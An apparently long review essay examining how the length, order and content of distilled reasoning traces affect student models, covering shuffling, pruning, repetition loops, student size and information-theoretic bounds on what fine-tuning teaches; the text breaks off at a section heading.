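*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tests whether text with no content can help a model. Models answered immediately after a fixed filler sequence, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, with no written reasoning. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%. But neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B a benefit from filler that lasted at test time. These tasks are far simpler than competition problems, so the result provides little direct evidence about s1, but it doesn't support the idea that training can make length useful regardless of content.

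### Scrambled numbers and scrambled steps

To compare the effects of structure and content, Li, Cao and colleagues damaged their 4,618 traces in different ways and trained a new model on each version. To alter the structure, they had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct split every trace into steps, with a break at each self-check, backtrack or change of direction. They then shuffled the steps, deleted them or replaced them with steps from other problems. They left the clean written solution after each trace unchanged.

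| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME24 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 54.2 |
| Unaltered | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| A third of steps shuffled | 85.6 | 33.3 | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
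| Two thirds of steps from other problems | 81.8 | 20.0 | 52.0 |
| All steps from other problems | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |
| All steps deleted | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |

The other two tests are AMC23 and OlympiadBench. The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the original model, but the model's four scores average 54.2.

Shuffling is the most useful of these changes because it alters only the order of the steps, leaving the example count, the token volume and the mathematics inside each step the same. Shuffling all the steps still removed most of the benefit of training, and the model's MATH500 score fell below what it was before fine-tuning. It also averaged 18,054 tokens on AIME24 problems, compared with 13,088 for the model trained on unaltered traces. So neither the amount of training text nor a habit of writing at length is enough to produce good reasoning.

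After training on shuffled steps, the model opened over 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It had learned the wording of self-correction but not when to use it. Removing that wording from the traces, however, did little damage.

Replacing two thirds of the steps in the training traces with steps from other problems also left the length of the model's output almost unchanged. The model averaged 12,864 tokens on AIME24 but solved half as many problems as the one trained on unaltered traces.

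The case that content hardly matters is weaker. Small differences in the averages mean little, since AIME24 and AMC23 together have only 70 problems. For example, removing 20% of the keywords gave a lower average (62.3) than removing half of them (65.9) or all of them (63.0). MATH500 scores are steadier, and there the model solved 18 fewer problems after training with random digits and 13 fewer after training without the keywords. These drops are smaller than the 37 from full shuffling, but they aren't negligible.

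Statistics may also explain why random digits do so little harm. With 70% of digits replaced by a random digit from 0 to 9, the true digit still appears 37% of the time, because some replacements happen to be right. Each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies will still rank the true digit first, at least where it can work out what that digit should be. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the score falls to 2.7%. The partial noise may therefore have done little harm because it averages out over thousands of traces, not because the numbers are unimportant.

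A wrong final answer is also a mild form of damage. Most of the steps that lead to one can be perfectly sound.

Shuffling a third of the steps lowered scores by 4.0 points on average, about as much as randomising 70% of the digits, so the two kinds of damage differ in effect only at higher doses. Shuffling damages content as well as structure, since a step may use a result that the trace hasn't derived yet. The experiments show that each step has to follow from the ones before it, but not that checking and backtracking are valuable, because no version kept the forward steps in order and dropped only the checks. Deleting every step comes closest, as it leaves a correct solution without any detours, but it also removes most of the text.

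### Where the training signal is

Response tokens also differ in how much a model can learn from them. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on individual tokens as they trained Qwen3-8B on traces from a later version of DeepSeek-R1. Before training, about 55% of the tokens already had a loss below 0.1, which means the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 90%. After training, the share was about 75%.

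This model therefore had little to learn from more than half of the text from the start. But about 20 points of the 75% figure are tokens that became easy during training, so the model did learn something from them.

Words that mark a turn in the argument, such as "Perhaps", "Another" and "Now", were the most common among the tokens that remained hardest to predict. Training cut the average loss on a representative group of these words from 3.5 to 1.5, raising their typical probability from about 3% to about 22%. The tokens inside a routine calculation are mostly predictable. If this pattern holds for other sets, token volume overstates how much a long trace teaches, and two traces of equal length can differ a good deal in how many decisions they contain.

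To explain a puzzle about teacher models, Li, Xi and colleagues collected about 500,000 mathematics problems, had both R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solve every one, and kept only the correct traces. They then trained four base models on each teacher's traces separately. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Base model | R1 traces | gpt-oss-120b traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
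| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

R1's traces are generally longer, so they provided more tokens for the same problems, but every student trained on them still did worse. The students fitted R1's text much better, with a training loss of 0.2 to 0.3 compared with about 0.6. Training for up to three times as many steps didn't close the performance gap, and neither did raising the output limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens for the three models that supported it.

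Li, Xi and colleagues' explanation is that R1 changes direction too often. They had another model label each step, and 33.3% of R1's steps proposed a new idea, compared with 22.5% of gpt-oss-120b's. In 53% of cases, R1 followed one proposal immediately with another instead of working out the first, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b. The students picked up the same tendencies and sometimes returned to dead ends they had already explored.

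Two interventions support this account. The first deleted a random 10% of steps from every trace, which clearly harmed students of gpt-oss-120b but hardly affected students of R1, some of which improved on individual tests. This is expected if many of R1's steps do not help reach the answer. The second removed whole traces from the R1 set while keeping the number of training steps the same. The measure of branching was the share of steps with words such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively".

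| R1 traces used | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000-token output limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.4 | 49.5 | 54.9 |
| Without the 20% that branch most | 59.4 | 51.2 | 58.0 |
| Only the half that branches least | 59.6 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Only the half that branches most | 56.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| Without the longest 20% | 54.5 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

Discarding a well-chosen half of the examples raised every score, but discarding the longest fifth lowered every score, by 2.9 to 6.5 points. The longest traces and the ones that branch most were largely different sets, so length isn't a good proxy for aimless exploration. Losing the longest traces may have lowered scores because long reasoning is valuable in itself, or only because those traces belonged to the hardest problems.

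Branching explains only part of the gap between teachers. The best filtered R1 set recovered 2.2 of the 5.3 points separating the two teachers on Qwen3-8B, and 1.8 of the 5.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B at the usual output limit. The gap was largest on Llama-3.1-8B, at 21 points, but the filtering results don't cover that model.

These results seem to conflict with LIMO's quality score, which gave a quarter of its weight to tentative words such as "perhaps" and "might". Li, Xi and colleagues got better student models by removing traces full of similar words. The two findings could both be right, since LIMO trained an instruction-tuned model on 800 examples, while Li, Xi and colleagues trained a base model on 500,000. But LIMO never tested the effect of favoring tentative words separately, so its gains may have come despite that choice.

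### Cutting traces down

Pruning offers a direct test of whether the amount of text matters, because researchers can remove tokens while keeping the same problems and the same teacher. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMOPro*, pruned s1K and both versions of LIMO. Claude 3.7 Sonnet split the traces into steps and helped to sort them into four kinds: forward progress, checking a result, trying a second method and correcting an error. Forward progress made up 71% of the tokens in s1K and 60% in the original LIMO, and Xiao and colleagues never removed any of it. They scored each of the remaining steps by how much it helped Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct predict the known answer:

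importance = mean loss on the answer without the step − mean loss with the step

If the answer tokens have a mean loss of 0.25 without a step and 0.20 with it, the step scores 0.05. A step that doesn't change the loss scores zero and is among the first removed. In each cell below, the original set comes first and the pruned one second. The percentages removed are for the AIME24 runs.

| Training set | Tokens removed | AIME24 | AMC23 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens written on AIME24 |
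|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1K | 4.4% | 37.9 / 42.1 | 80.9 / 83.1 | 60.7 / 61.6 | 6,646 / 4,716 |
| LIMO | 8.8% | 56.7 / 63.3 | 91.9 / 93.8 | 67.2 / 71.2 | 12,497 / 10,588 |
| Revised LIMO | 5.3% | 66.3 / 71.2 | 94.4 / 96.6 | 70.2 / 74.2 | 13,896 / 12,163 |

All nine scores went up, but the gains are probably inflated. Xiao and colleagues made several pruned versions of each set and seem to have picked the best one for each test, since the token counts differ from test to test. They also compared their own newly trained models with the published s1 and LIMO models, so some of the difference is ordinary variation between training runs.

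The cuts are also too small to refute the idea that volume matters. In the mathematics results from *DeGMatch*, each doubling of trace length added roughly 2.4 points. At that rate, removing 9% of the tokens would lower the score by about 0.3 points, which no test here could detect.

A control on s1K helps separate the effect of choosing which steps to remove from the effect of training on less text. It randomly removed the same number of tokens from the same three kinds of step. Accuracy hardly changed on AIME24 (36.7%) or AMC23 (81.3%) and fell by 2.6 points on GPQA Diamond. Any gain from pruning must therefore come from choosing the right steps to remove, not from training on less text.

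Removing 4.4% of the tokens in s1K shortened the models' AIME24 answers by 29%, and the random control shortened them by 28%, so a model evidently doesn't just copy the average length of its training traces. One possible reason is that the pruned steps restart traces that could have ended, and a model that sees fewer of them stops more readily. The shorter answers were about as accurate as the longer ones, which also counts against length as the source of s1's ability.

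On LIMO, AIME24 accuracy was highest when Xiao and colleagues removed 20% to 30% of the checking and correcting steps, or about 3% to 5% of all tokens. Accuracy declined with heavier pruning, so some of the checking is worth learning from. In separate runs, they trained on forward progress alone and then added back one kind of step at a time. Adding back error correction gave the best balance of accuracy and length on several of the sets, so a model may learn more from mistakes and their correction than from repeated confirmation of a correct result.

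By their token counts, the original LIMO has 5.1 million tokens, well under the 13.4 million its training limit would allow, and the revised LIMO has 8.9 million. The revised model scored higher with 17 fewer examples but 72% more tokens.

Larger cuts are harder to make safely. When Li, Cao and colleagues deleted a third of the steps at random, MATH500 accuracy fell by only one point, but AIME24 accuracy fell from 40.0% to 23.3%. Deleting two thirds brought the average over the four tests back to about the level of the original model. The steps were removed regardless of their purpose, so the cuts broke chains of reasoning as well as shortening the text.

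Compression within sentences can remove more while keeping every step. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns*, look for phrases that recur across traces with different names and numbers, shorten one example of each, and apply the same edit everywhere. This cut the cost of rewriting by a median of 90.7% compared with rewriting each trace individually, with a median loss of 1.21 points. Because both methods train on shortened text, that loss comes from sharing edits rather than from compression.

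Their comparison of two ways to shorten a phrase, deleting its less important words or having a language model rewrite it, is more relevant here. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.8% after training on traces with deletions and 65.4% after training on rewritten ones, although its reasoning was similar in length (366 and 396 tokens). On GSM8K, it scored 85.1% and 89.8%, using 137 and 156 tokens. Rewriting can preserve a link between two steps that deletion would break, which would fit the damage done by shuffling. But these traces are only a few hundred tokens long, and the students' own model wrote them, so the comparison doesn't show how far a developer could compress a 5,000-token trace from a stronger teacher.

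## When do longer traces do harm?

Training on s1K raised a 32-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score by nine points. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-Mini on s1K in *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, and its score fell by almost 25 points.

| Training of Phi-4-Mini | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| LIMO | 6.7 | 57.8 | 24.8 |
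| s1K | 3.0 | 47.0 | 26.3 |
| Large pool of R1 traces | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| The same, then a selected subset | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |

Both small sets lowered the GPQA Diamond score to about 25%, the level of random guessing. But long traces aren't always bad for this model, because a pool covering about 1.6 million problems raised all three scores. LIMO also did less damage than s1K, although its examples are probably longer (about 6,200 tokens by Xiao and colleagues' count, against 4,700 for s1K).

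### How long reasoning fails

The simplest failure is reaching the token limit before giving an answer, as Kopiczko and colleagues' one-epoch models often did. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) lists this as a limitation even with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

Errors can also build up. If a solution needs n steps, every step has to be right, and each goes wrong independently with probability e, then:

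chance of a correct answer = (1 − e)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it gets a 10-step solution right 90% of the time and a 100-step solution 37%. These figures are too low for a model that catches its own mistakes. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) found that length alone rarely causes early failure. Of the small reasoning models it tested, only an 8-billion-parameter one distilled from R1 clearly fell below the paper's reliability threshold at 128 steps, the longest chain length. That model still got 70% right, which would mean an error rate of about 0.3% per step. Small models can follow long chains if the individual steps are easy enough.

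Some long answers are loops, in which the model repeats the same passage until it reaches the length limit. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines a student model that had already found three valid solutions to part of a problem but kept rechecking them. At one point where the student looped, its teacher assigned much more probability than the student did to the step that would advance the argument. At a later point the teacher got stuck too, perhaps because the preceding text was already confused.

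This student seems to have learned how to recheck but not when, like the model that Li, Cao and colleagues trained on shuffled steps. A trace may therefore be too hard for a small student even when every sentence in it is simple.

### s1K against s1K-1.1 on small students

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models trained on s1K with ones trained on s1K-1.1, which has the same questions but longer traces from R1. It used GPT-4o-mini to check the wrong answers for repetition, counting only content that appeared far more than ten times.

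Smaller models repeated themselves more, and so did models trained on the longer traces. Over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on s1K-1.1 were repetitions. In one response to an AIME24 problem, it wrote "wait" 577 times and repeated one paragraph 180 times without reaching an answer.

The 60% is a share of wrong answers, not of all answers. The 1.5B model trained on s1K got 57% of MATH500 wrong. If the s1K-1.1 model did about as well, roughly a third of all its answers were loops.

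Accuracy doesn't follow the same pattern. In each cell, the s1K score comes first and the s1K-1.1 score second.

| Student size | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.6 / not reported | 6.7 / not reported | 17.7 / not reported |
| 3B | 57.9 / 63.0 | 6.7 / 13.3 | 24.7 / 28.8 |
| 7B | 74.0 / 77.0 | 10.0 / 26.7 | 16.7 / 39.4 |
| 14B | 79.4 / 84.0 | 23.3 / 30.0 | 41.4 / 57.6 |
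| 32B | 87.0 / 89.6 | 36.7 / 43.3 | 60.1 / 62.1 |

Models of 3B parameters and larger scored higher on every test when trained on the longer traces, despite the extra repetition. R1 is also the better teacher, so the gain may have nothing to do with length. The comparison is missing for the 1.5B model, where longer traces were most likely to hurt. The table also omits the models' scores before training, so we can't tell from it whether either set helped the small ones.

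Zhang and colleagues give average output lengths for only a few models. On MATH500, a 7B model trained on s1 data averaged 4,843 tokens per answer. Its accuracy of 77.0% suggests it is the s1K-1.1 model. DeepSeek's distilled models, trained on 800,000 examples, averaged 5,870 tokens at 1.5B and 4,078 at 7B. The 1.5B model's answers were 44% longer than the 7B model's, and it scored about eight points lower.

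Much of this text seems unnecessary. The token that ends a response was among the five most probable next tokens at the end of 87.5% of repeated blocks. Zhang and colleagues raised that token's probability, which cut the 7B s1 model's average answer from 4,843 to 1,984 tokens without changing its accuracy.

They suggest that ordinary fine-tuning gives the end token too little emphasis, because it appears only once per trace and counts like any other token. Both sets contain 1,000 end tokens, so their number can't explain why the longer traces cause more repetition. But if the loss is averaged over tokens, each end token gets a smaller share of the weight in the set with longer traces.

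### The size at which long traces win

Comparing s1K with s1K-1.1 means comparing long traces with even longer ones. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared long traces with ordinary worked solutions. They started with the 7,500 training problems from MATH and kept only those that both teacher models solved. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the long traces, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. The student models trained for two epochs, and their scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

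| Student | Long traces | Short traces | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
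| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Long traces start to give better results somewhere between 3 and 8 billion parameters. The exact point is uncertain, because most of the 1.7-point lead at 7B comes from two AIME problems. Without AIME, the lead is about half a point. The Llama result at 8B is firmer, since neither model solved any AIME problems and the one trained on long traces scored higher on all four other tests.

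A model's earlier training matters as well as its size. Long traces hurt a mathematics-specialised 1.5B model much less than the general model of the same size, and small models without instruction tuning generally had more trouble with them. Li, Yue and colleagues suspect that small students lack the mathematical knowledge to follow the traces. Two epochs may also be too few to learn to finish a long trace, since models in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments finished much more often after repeated passes.

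Mixing long and short traces worked better than using either alone. With one long trace for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9% and Llama-3.2-3B 35.1%, about two points above short traces alone. The Qwen model's answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on long traces and 576 after short ones. Adding more long traces to the mix lowered its score.

A later test, *MI-Distillation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), didn't reproduce this benefit. It also used 7,500 MATH problems and the same 3B students, but with a newer version of QwQ as the long-trace teacher. On the Qwen student, the same mix averaged 34.6% over seven tests, above long traces (32.3%) but below short ones (37.8%). The ranking was the same on the Llama student. *MI-Distillation* averaged several sampled answers per problem, where the earlier study had used one, so its scores are less affected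 by chance. It also limited outputs to 8,192 tokens, about half the earlier limit, which may have disadvantaged models trained on long traces.

### A fall, then a recovery with more examples

These comparisons used about 7,500 problems. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, varied the number of long traces from 8,000 to 220,000. They trained nine instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one correct R1 trace per problem, and averaged the scores over AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500.

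The smallest set lowered scores across all the model families. Gemma-3-1B fell from 24% to about 6%, and even Qwen2.5-14B fell from 50% to 45%. More traces raised the scores again. The 14B model was well above its original score after 16,000 examples and reached 66% after 32,000, while Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 to pass its original score. Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B never returned to their original scores. With all 220,000 traces, Gemma-3-1B reached 15%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 11%, compared with 14% before training.

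Luo and colleagues argue that a small set teaches the style of long reasoning before the skill. Training on 8,000 traces raised the share of the Qwen models' MATH500 answers that contained some self-checking from under 5% to about 75%. In the 1.5B and 3B models, answers with self-checking were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without. With more examples, accuracy rose and answers got shorter.

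One test of whether errors were building up used arithmetic expressions with 5 to 15 operations, which need no mathematical insight. After training on 8,000 traces, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy dropped by 30%, while its average answer grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. In one example, the original 3B model correctly reached 11,440. The version trained on 8,000 traces added 50 to 11,250 and got 11,290, then repeated the mistake when it checked its work and ended with 11,430. The version trained on 64,000 traces checked the same sum several ways and got it right.

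The number of examples therefore matters again for small students. If the traces average 6,000 tokens, like the random R1 traces in *DeGMatch*, the smallest set holds about 48 million tokens, ten times as many as s1K, yet training on it made the models worse. Longer traces would give the student more of the text it already imitates badly, while new problems would show it more cases of when to check, move on or stop.

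The experiment doesn't prove that the examples matter more than the tokens, because both grew together at a roughly constant mean length. The batch size also grew, from 8 examples to 128, so every run made 3,000 to 4,000 updates. The learning rate stayed at five times the rate Li, Yue and colleagues used for students of similar size. A high rate with tiny batches gives noisy updates, which could explain part of the initial fall, especially in the 14B model. Luo and colleagues didn't train on the 8,000 traces with larger batches or for more than four epochs.

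*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) makes the pattern more believable. It shows mathematically that when training contexts are short, more training text can at first increase errors in long reasoning and only later stabilise it.

The fall also affected later reinforcement learning. At 0.5B, 1.5B and 3B, models first fine-tuned on 8,000 traces stayed behind models that had skipped fine-tuning on traces. Those first fine-tuned on 128,000 traces finished ahead, including the 0.5B model, which was below its original score when reinforcement learning began.

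### The best length for a given student

Lan and colleagues tried to get traces of intermediate length by blending the two teachers, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The models share an architecture, so the researchers could average their weights in different proportions. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B on correct solutions from each blend.

| Weight of the short-answer teacher | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC23 |
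|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (long traces) | 80.8 | 54.1 | 27.0 |
| 20% | 83.1 | 58.7 | 32.3 |
| 40% | 84.0 | 63.5 | 36.9 |
| 60% | 84.5 | 62.2 | 39.2 |
| 80% | 84.6 | 63.2 | 38.0 |
| 100% (short traces) | 83.5 | 62.2 | 35.0 |

The best results come from the middle of the range, where traces are much closer in length to the short ones than to the long ones. In a similar pair of 14B teachers, the average MATH500 answer fell from 2,617 tokens at 0% to 722 at 60% and 532 at 100%. Slightly longer solutions therefore helped this student a little, while fully long ones hurt it a lot.

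Lan and colleagues also chose a solution for each problem separately, using a score that favours text the student finds surprising but not out of reach:

score = Σ S × (1 − U)⁴ ÷ Σ S

S is the student's loss on a token, and U is the total probability it gives to tokens it ranks above that one. Suppose the student gives the correct token 20% and ranks only one token higher, at 30%. The factor (1 − U)⁴ is then 0.24. If the correct token has a probability of 1% and the tokens above it add up to 95%, the factor is almost zero, so the loss on that token contributes almost nothing. Choosing solutions this way gave an average of 47.1% on five tests, compared with 44.0% for random choices from the same pool.

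Very long traces can harm larger students too. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) trained a 30B model that could already reason at length. Removing teacher traces of more than 16,000 tokens raised its score on HMMT25, a mathematics competition, from 78.3% to 82.5% and left its score on a second test about the same. Li, Xi and colleagues had found the opposite with smaller students, where removing the longest fifth of R1's traces lowered every score. The two findings could both be right, because Li, Xi and colleagues removed a fixed share of the traces, while the 2026 paper removed those above a fixed length.

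A larger student can learn from longer traces, but it doesn't necessarily need to write more. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) derives a best length at test time, which gets shorter as models become more capable. The results in *Through the Valley* fit this. After training on 32,000 traces, the 14B model scored 66% with answers of about 4,000 tokens, while the 7B model scored 53% with about 5,000.

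### Picking the longest, and giving the model more room

Always picking the longest traces is a poor rule because the best length depends on the size of the student model. For a model of 3 billion parameters or fewer and a few thousand examples, shorter traces are the better choice. From about 7 billion parameters upwards, picking the longest is safer in mathematics, though an upper cutoff may still help. Long traces can also help small models, since 220,000 of them improved a 1.5B model and the longer s1K-1.1 traces did better than s1K at 3B. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that small students learn better from short solutions, which is too simple as a general rule.

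A higher output limit might remove some of the harm, but probably not most of it. Phi-4-Mini lost 25 points on MATH500 even though Xu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens. The 3B student in Li, Yue and colleagues' study averaged 3,385 tokens per answer with a limit of about 16,000, so at most about a fifth of its answers can have reached the limit. The same calculation gives at most 22% for the 7B model on the arithmetic test, where accuracy fell by 30%.

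A higher token limit is more likely to change the results in *MI-Distillation*, because its limit was only 8,192 tokens and QwQ itself averaged over 5,200 on the hardest MATH500 problems. Raising the limit can clearly help a student that is still making progress. Li, Xi and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B model gained about five points this way. It would help the 1.5B model that repeated one paragraph 180 times much less.

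## Does the token count weaken the case that fine-tuning reveals latent ability?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that 1,000 examples were enough for s1 because the base model had already met a great deal of reasoning in pretraining. They write that "the ability to perform reasoning is already present in our model" and that fine-tuning only activates it. They offer this as a hypothesis. As an argument, it has three steps:

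1. A thousand examples are too few to teach a skill such as competition mathematics.
2. After training on a thousand examples, the model has the skill.
3. So the model must already have had the skill, and the training only brought it out.

The second step overstates the change a little, because the base model could already solve about a quarter of the AIME24 problems.

Token volume matters for the first step because whether a set is too small to teach something depends on how much information it contains, not how many examples it has.

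### How much could a thousand traces teach?

A model's loss can be converted into an amount of information, because a model that predicts a text well can also compress it. A token that the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit to record, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes three. The loss is measured in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

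Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same prompts. Only Alice has the responses. She sends Bob each response in a code based on the model's predictions, and both then make the same update to their copies. At the end Bob has the trained model, although Alice never sent any weights. The length of her message is the sum of the losses on the first pass through the data, so the responses can't have taught the model more than that.

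Suppose the loss on that first pass averages 0.5 nats per token.

| Set | Response tokens | Total loss | Information, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 responses of 100 tokens | 100,000 | 50,000 nats | 72,000 bits (9 kilobytes) |
| 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens | 5 million | 2.5 million nats | 3.6 million bits (450 kilobytes) |

Both sets have a thousand examples, but the long traces can hold 50 times as much information. A full-length novel would fit in 450 kilobytes of plain text.

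The figure of 0.5 nats per token is only illustrative, and the loss probably differs between the two kinds of text. Student models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had losses of 0.2 to 0.3, while short answers may well have a higher loss per token because they contain less repetition. At 0.25 nats per token for the traces and 1.5 for the short answers, the totals would be 225 and 27 kilobytes, and the ratio would fall from 50 to about eight.

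The loss is an upper bound on what a set teaches because much of what surprises a model is useless to it. If every trace ended with a random ten-digit code, the codes would add about 33,000 bits to the message and teach the model nothing about the next code. The same goes for a teacher's arbitrary choice between "Let's see" and "Now consider". Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the loss that remains after training:

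excess description length = sum of first-pass losses − n × final loss per new example

Here n is the number of examples. On random labels, the result is zero on average. If the loss on the long traces averages 0.50 nats per token on the first pass and the trained model has a loss of 0.45 on new traces, the model has absorbed 0.05 nats per token. Over 5 million tokens that comes to 45 kilobytes, a tenth of the original estimate. Even this may partly be phrases the teacher uses often, since learning them also makes new traces easier to predict.

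### Is 450 kilobytes a lot?

The bound for the long traces is tiny compared with what a model learns in pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model learns about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. Over the 10 trillion tokens the paper assumes for GPT-4, that makes 30 trillion bits, about 8 million times the bound. The estimate is rough, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

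Pretraining covers every subject and language in the data, though, while the first step of the argument is about a single skill. Reinforcement learning is a closer comparison. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning gives a model only about one bit per attempt, since the feedback is little more than whether the answer was right. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained to reason this way, made about 5.3 million attempts, so by that estimate it received about 5.3 million bits. A thousand long traces contain up to 3.6 million bits. If the reinforcement learning run was big enough to teach reasoning, a thousand traces can't be ruled out as too small. But someone who believes that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities can accept the comparison and conclude that fine-tuning on the traces does the same.

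The estimate already accounts for most tokens in a trace being predictable, because the average loss of 0.5 includes the easy tokens. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports a token accuracy of about 76% after one epoch, which confirms that most tokens are predictable. Stored as plain text, the 5 million tokens would take up more than 20 megabytes, over 40 times the estimate.

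The success of training repeatedly on a few hundred examples is harder to dismiss as evidence of latent ability. By the same calculation, 400 traces contain at most 180 kilobytes of information, and repeating them adds none. They still produced a better model than one pass over 51,200 traces, so the amount of information in the data evidently didn't limit the scores. But 180 kilobytes is still more than enough to teach a model something.

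The repeated runs also show a flaw in measuring learning by loss. The models became much better at solving problems, but their loss on new traces ended up higher than it started. Excess description length, which is meant to measure how much a model has absorbed, would therefore be negative. Loss measures only how well a model predicts the teacher's text, which is a different ability from solving problems.

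### Training on responses without instructions

Some of the best evidence for latent ability comes from experiments that remove one kind of information from the training set, whatever the total token count. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on LIMA's responses with the instructions deleted, so the training data contained examples of good answers but didn't show which request each one answered. They used length-controlled AlpacaEval to compare this model and several others with a Llama-2-7B trained on LIMA with the instructions included. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

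| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the usual training |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Training only on poems and their titles | 23.7% |
| Three handwritten rules, no training | 24.4% |
| Training on LIMA's responses alone | 43.3% |

Training on the responses alone closed most of the gap. OLMo-7B, whose developers hadn't deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, gave almost the same result (43.7%, up from 4.7%). A model could infer the missing instruction from responses that begin by restating the request, but Hewitt and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10% of LIMA's responses do this, and removing the restatements barely changed the OLMo result.

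They also tested whether the base model could already match responses to instructions. Given an instruction from Alpaca, Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right response than to one from another example 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. The base model could therefore already match them, but it gave other continuations, such as a further list of questions, a higher probability than either response.

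The three rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, penalise repetition and adjust the probabilities of 15 words. The first two deal with stopping and looping, which also account for many of the failures after training on long traces. But a model with these rules wins only 24% of comparisons, so they don't replace fine-tuning.

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) repeated the response-only experiment with four newer models and three datasets. Averaged over the datasets, human raters judged about 90% of Gemma 2 9B's answers acceptable. When raters compared Llama-3.1-8B trained on LIMA's responses alone with the version trained on full examples, they called 82% of the pairs a tie and preferred the full version in 13%. GPT-4, which had to choose a winner, chose the full version 60% of the time.

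An and colleagues also added refusals to the response-only training data, each explaining the policy behind it, but left out the requests that had prompted them. The resulting models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on complete pairs. They had to recognise which new requests fell under the policy, even though no fine-tuning example paired a request with the policy.

An and colleagues conclude that models learn to process instructions during pretraining, perhaps from question-and-answer threads on sites such as Stack Exchange. This is convincing for instruction following, because the model can't have learned the link between request and response from fine-tuning data that doesn't contain it.

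The result doesn't carry over to reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, fell from 55.7% to 43.6% after training on Alpaca's responses alone, and to 51.0% after ordinary instruction tuning. The equivalent experiment for s1, training on traces without their problems, would probably reveal little, since a trace usually starts by restating the problem and then contains the whole method for solving it.

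### A short message can contain a new method

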